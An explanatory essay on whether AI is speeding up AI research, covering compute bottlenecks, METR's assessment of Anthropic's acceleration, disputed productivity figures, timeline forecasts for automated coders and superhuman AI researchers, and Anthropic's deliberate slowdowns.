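Faster output increases the competition for chips between AI agents and experiments, because generating tokens faster takes more hardware per token. Suppose AI agents do all of a laboratory's research labour, generate tokens continuously, and use 5% of its research chips. If the laboratory moves them to a service that is 2.5 times as fast and needs twice as many chips per token, the agents will use five times as many chips, or 25% of the total, and the experiments' share will fall from 95% to 75%. The faster labour alone would make algorithmic progress 1.66 times as fast, but the loss of chips for experiments reduces that to 1.49, which is still a net gain. At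 six times the speed and six times the chips per token, the same agents would need 180% of the laboratory's research chips, so the laboratory would have to run far fewer agents.

Chan and colleagues calculate that a company like OpenAI could in principle run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Such a company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. But the AI researchers would take up all the chips that now serve customers, and they would still share the same compute for experiments. If a laboratory had one experiment-sized group of chips for every thousand of them, most would be waiting to run an experiment.

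### Experiments with living things

An AI laboratory can buy more chips or use smaller models, but a biologist can't make a mouse grow up faster. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues separate the time a project needs into work that AI and robots could speed up and biological processes that take as long as they take:

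total time = compressible time / speedup + fixed time.

From a review of published results, they assume that advanced AI could make cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning and analysis, up to 100 times as fast. For physical tasks, such as preparing samples and running laboratory equipment, they assume up to 25 times. Current AI might manage twice the speed for both. Their example is a project of 36 months, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, of which three are fixed. It would take this many months:

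| | Physical work at present speed | Twice as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at present speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Twice as fast | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If only the cognitive work speeds up, the project takes just over a year, and instant thinking would save only another week. Adding robots cuts this to 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for cells or animals.

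The example counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work, which is optimistic. Ethics approval takes 50 days or more on average. One study found that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper per round. If those two waits stayed the same, the fastest version of the project would take about nine months, and the speedup would fall from tenfold to fourfold.

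Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the assumed speedups. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about carrying out experiments. The researchers found large gains more plausible for writing papers and getting approvals. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of a treatment. Eight people's opinions can't settle what future AI will do, but these two delays don't depend on the researcher's intelligence.

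The large speedups for physical work also come largely from running many experiments at once. One automated chemistry system, which handled 16 samples in parallel, carried out 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, they would have taken 344 days, about 43 times as long. If the system ran day and night with every place full, each experiment took about four and a half hours, roughly the half day that a chemist would need. A chemist who had to see one result before choosing the next experiment would therefore have waited about as long as when working by hand.

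## What forecasts of faster AI research assume, and what has been measured

Forecasts of AI progress have to put numbers on two uncertain things: how much research labour AI adds, and how far a shortage of experiments limits what that labour achieves. One of the most detailed attempts is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project. It describes AI research as a loop:

1. A model's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is the computing power that went into training it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling either has the same effect.
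2. More effective compute lets AI do more of a laboratory's programming. The forecast adds up human and AI coding labour, with a deduction for the losses from working in parallel.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the laboratory gets through, by a CES function.
4. Research taste determines how much the laboratory learns from each experiment. AI raises the average once its taste exceeds that of some human researchers.
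5. The experiments make training methods more efficient, but each further improvement takes more research than the last.
6. Better methods and additional chips produce the next model, and the loop starts again.

Suppose AI quadruples coding labour while the number of chips stays the same, and this raises the number of useful experiments by 50%. If better taste also makes each experiment 20% more valuable, algorithmic progress becomes 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as fast. If, as Greenblatt assumes, algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast.

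Faster output can affect this loop only by increasing the coding labour a laboratory gets from AI or by helping the laboratory choose better experiments. A more capable model or enough extra copies of the existing one could have the same effect.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the last step of the forecast in August, so that a better training method improves the laboratory's AI only after a training run instead of immediately. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. If each run takes three months and the next starts as soon as it ends, a method discovered at a random moment takes an average of four and a half months to produce a new model: six weeks until the next run starts and three months for the run itself. Faster agents would find more improvements in that time, but they would not get the new model any sooner.

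### Dating the Automated Coder

The forecast's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when it will arrive, the forecasters need a measure of how far today's models fall short.

Lifland and colleagues originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. For leading models, this was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continues, models will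 reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about a year after that. But nobody knows which of these, if either, would be enough, and Lifland and colleagues consider this a huge weakness of the method.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, the time until it reaches U is

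d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, as these calculations with the same doubling time show:

| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
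| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second developer trial | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | A private estimate by Greenblatt for all research labour | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

A third method extrapolates revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts still differed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

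### The dispute over fourfold productivity

The highest of those uplift figures comes from Anthropic's employees, who estimated in April that AI made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic said it took the result seriously, and that the result matched the company's experience. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought a fourfold serial labour acceleration was very unlikely and estimated the true figure at about 1.55 times.

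The labour and compute equation from the previous section implies that overall AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast with a figure of 1.55, and 1.75 times as fast with the survey's figure. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed the higher figure.

There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, which Anthropic had used to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's first developer trial had already shown that people can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down.

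Records of merged code don't depend on self-assessment, but they measure quantity instead of quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. For this reason, the company calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless infers from it that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if research depends equally on code and on other work in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write long programs for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Others at METR disagree with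 Kwa's conclusion.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then work out how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

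METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

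METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been understated, in which case its true acceleration was smaller than 1.9, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public data are not enough to settle either explanation, so the 1.4 is a good reason to take the lower half of METR's range seriously.

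METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors influenced the speedup in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the limits in the previous section, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI.

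METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", not just the bottleneck analysis. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. The public benchmark scores can show that progress sped up but not how much of the speedup came from AI, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on that.

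METR controlled its own conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

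The disagreement over one number also shows how imprecise these estimates are. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

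The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

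### From 1.7 times the pace to 3.7 times the labour

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to Anthropic's acceleration. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a doubling and other causes for 20%. Because speedups multiply, AI's part would then be 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

Greenblatt's equation can then run backwards, from the pace of progress to the labour behind it. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast and a third of it comes from training compute that grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be

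(1.7 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.05

times as fast. With experiment compute also on its old path, the serial labour acceleration is

2.05^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.7.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate becomes much larger in this calculation. The table assumes throughout that AI caused 80% of the acceleration:

| Overall pace at Anthropic | Part caused by AI | Algorithmic progress | Serial labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
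| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 (trend with all developers) | 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.05 | 3.7 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 fits the first row and the staff survey's 4 fits the third, although METR measured a later period than the survey. Both estimates could have been right at different times. One version of the AI Futures Project's new forecast assumes that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, which by the same equation requires 1.6 times the labour. If the labour multiplier had reached 3.7 by autumn, uplift minus 1 rose from 0.6 to 2.7, more than quadrupling in about half a year.

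The labour required also depends on the labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55, a pace of 1.7 requires 2.8 times the labour, and with 0.3 it requires 11 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at higher figures. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She says that for AI to double overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. With an exponent of about 0.5, that would take four to nine times the labour.

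She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and a laboratory used to achieve one doubling a year. Its effort had to grow 1.5-fold a year to keep that pace. At two doublings a year, effort has to grow 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold. If hiring and new chips still supply only 1.5-fold growth, the gain from AI has to grow by half every year to prevent a slowdown. The 3.7 does not include this effect, so the true figure could be higher.

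Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. Similar earlier answers were probably too high, so this only weakly supports her estimate.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. The comparison describes the value of the help and doesn't imply that Anthropic's models write ten times as fast, since models that make better decisions could provide the same benefit.

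### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The project estimates that this speedup is five months ahead of its scenario *AI 2027*. In August, progress had seemed to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The new forecasts concern a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival in several ways:

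| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

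Most of the trend methods don't assume further acceleration. They give early dates because the recent trend is already steep. The last method gives the earliest date because it adds the feedback loop. That date moves later if the runs must also match a pace of 1.2 in May.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo had previously expected this soonest, giving it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

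The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and misleading staff reports or benchmark scores could skew several results at once. Another problem is that the February date comes from the few runs of the old model that matched METR's finding, and the forecasters could not work out why the model as a whole had been wrong. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may match November's figure by luck and be no better than the others at predicting 2027.

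A surprising measurement can also be wrong. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 4% chance of the pace being at least 1.7, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if that was true and 10% of the time if it was false. After the report, the probability should rise to 25% (0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096)). The forecasters could fairly reply that the 4% came from a model they no longer trust. If the starting probability were 20%, the same report would raise it to 67%.

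### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Several critics accept that Anthropic's models are improving faster but doubt that AI assistance is the main reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers the plausible alternative that Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the industry's best models should be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

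METR partly accepts this. It thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but claims that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration now. If the cause was a one-off improvement in training, scores over the coming year should rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas growing help from AI should bend the line further upwards. Nostalgebraist finds that the data so far are sparse and noisy but follow a roughly straight line.

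dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this view, part of the apparent acceleration came from making a bigger model. METR's data do count against the idea that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz points out that people who looked only at public models could reasonably see one, but that the scores of unreleased models make the steeper trend much clearer.

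Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, further objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR's statement that growth in training compute wasn't the cause doesn't rule this out, because experiments use separate computing power.

In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and experiment compute both double relative to their old paths, algorithmic progress doubles too. A pace of 1.7 then needs only about twice the labour and twice the chips, instead of 3.7 times the labour alone. Labour would account for 55% of the gain and chips for 45%, so AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. The calculation assumes Anthropic could get those chips easily. If it had to take them from customers or training, it would have added fewer, and AI's share would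 be higher.

The additional chips could also count as an effect of AI, since the company bought them to test ideas that AI had made easy to produce. But if each gain in labour needs a matching gain in chips, progress can keep accelerating only as fast as companies can get chips, however fast their agents write.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that research labour and computing power complement each other, so a laboratory with much faster thinkers would soon be limited by the number of experiments it could run. This view is consistent with METR's figures, since a doubling at one company doesn't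 establish that a second doubling will be as easy.

The METR report made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). For progress to keep accelerating, better models must supply a lot more research labour, the extra labour must help even without more chips, and the resulting research must produce substantially better models.

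The evidence is strongest for the first. On the second, Davidson thinks a doubling from labour alone rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, which some economists hold, but not a bottleneck that appears later. The CES function from the previous section supports this. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double algorithmic progress, which limits overall progress to 1.67 times its old pace. A measured 1.7 is already slightly above that limit. An elasticity of about 0.7 is still possible, and it has very different consequences from Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas function:

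| Algorithmic progress | Labour needed, Cobb-Douglas | Labour needed, elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 times as fast | 3.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 4.1 times as fast | 13 times | About 260 times |

The two functions are hard to tell apart today because nobody knows Anthropic's labour uplift to within a factor of two, but the next doubling would make the difference clear. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew, even the strictest views are still consistent with the acceleration, because it didn't come from labour alone.

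Doubting AI's role in the recent acceleration need not lead to slower forecasts, however. Davidson argues that if AI did little of the work behind it, then improving AI must have become easier for some other reason, such as better training methods. Each unit of research would then achieve more than people thought, which strengthens the third part of the loop. This argument is weaker if reasoning training was a one-off gain that Anthropic has now used up. Davidson also expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

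Better benchmark scores may also not mean better performance on other work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that METR considers the link between well-specified tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain. Much of AI research is deciding what to try when no benchmark gives the answer. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts depend on AI improving at this too, and on its research taste improving steadily enough to extrapolate.

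### How much of this is output speed

None of this evidence separates the effect of output speed from the effects of capability and the number of copies. METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long a person would need, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might finish a 27-hour task in 20 minutes or in two days. Staff surveys and counts of merged code combine the effects of everything that changed over the same period, including better models, more agents and new tools. METR's assessment of Anthropic also includes the effects of any changes in training methods and experiment compute.

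Still, faster output probably contributed little to the doubling, for two reasons. First, ordinary services did not write noticeably faster at the end of 2026 than earlier in the year, while the models became far more capable. Second, even if Anthropic used faster services internally, as it may have, the gain was likely small. If writing tokens takes a third of research working time, output 2.5 times as fast gives a serial labour acceleration of 1.25. By Greenblatt's equation, that speeds up overall progress by about 9%, before counting the chips that fast output takes from experiments. An effect of that size would be too small to detect given METR's confidence interval.

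Anthropic could measure the effect of faster output on research directly, because its fast mode runs the same model at a higher speed. Each week, it could turn the mode on for randomly chosen research teams and off for the others, while keeping each team's number of agents and experiment compute fixed. Comparing how many experiments the teams finished with and without fast mode would show how much speed helps. Judging whether they also learned more from those experiments would take longer.

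### Deliberate delays

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, or at least don't slow down substantially on purpose. Anthropic has already slowed down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

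The last measure directly interrupts the feedback loop, because it keeps the newest model from helping with research on its successor. If a new model arrived every three months, researchers would be without it for about 15% of the time that it was the newest. They would still have the previous model, so they would lose less than 15% of their progress.

The longer delay may also set back AI progress less than it seems. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The setback would be much larger if experiments also stopped, or if all the leading companies observed the delay.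 Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make their forecasts of 2027 wrong.
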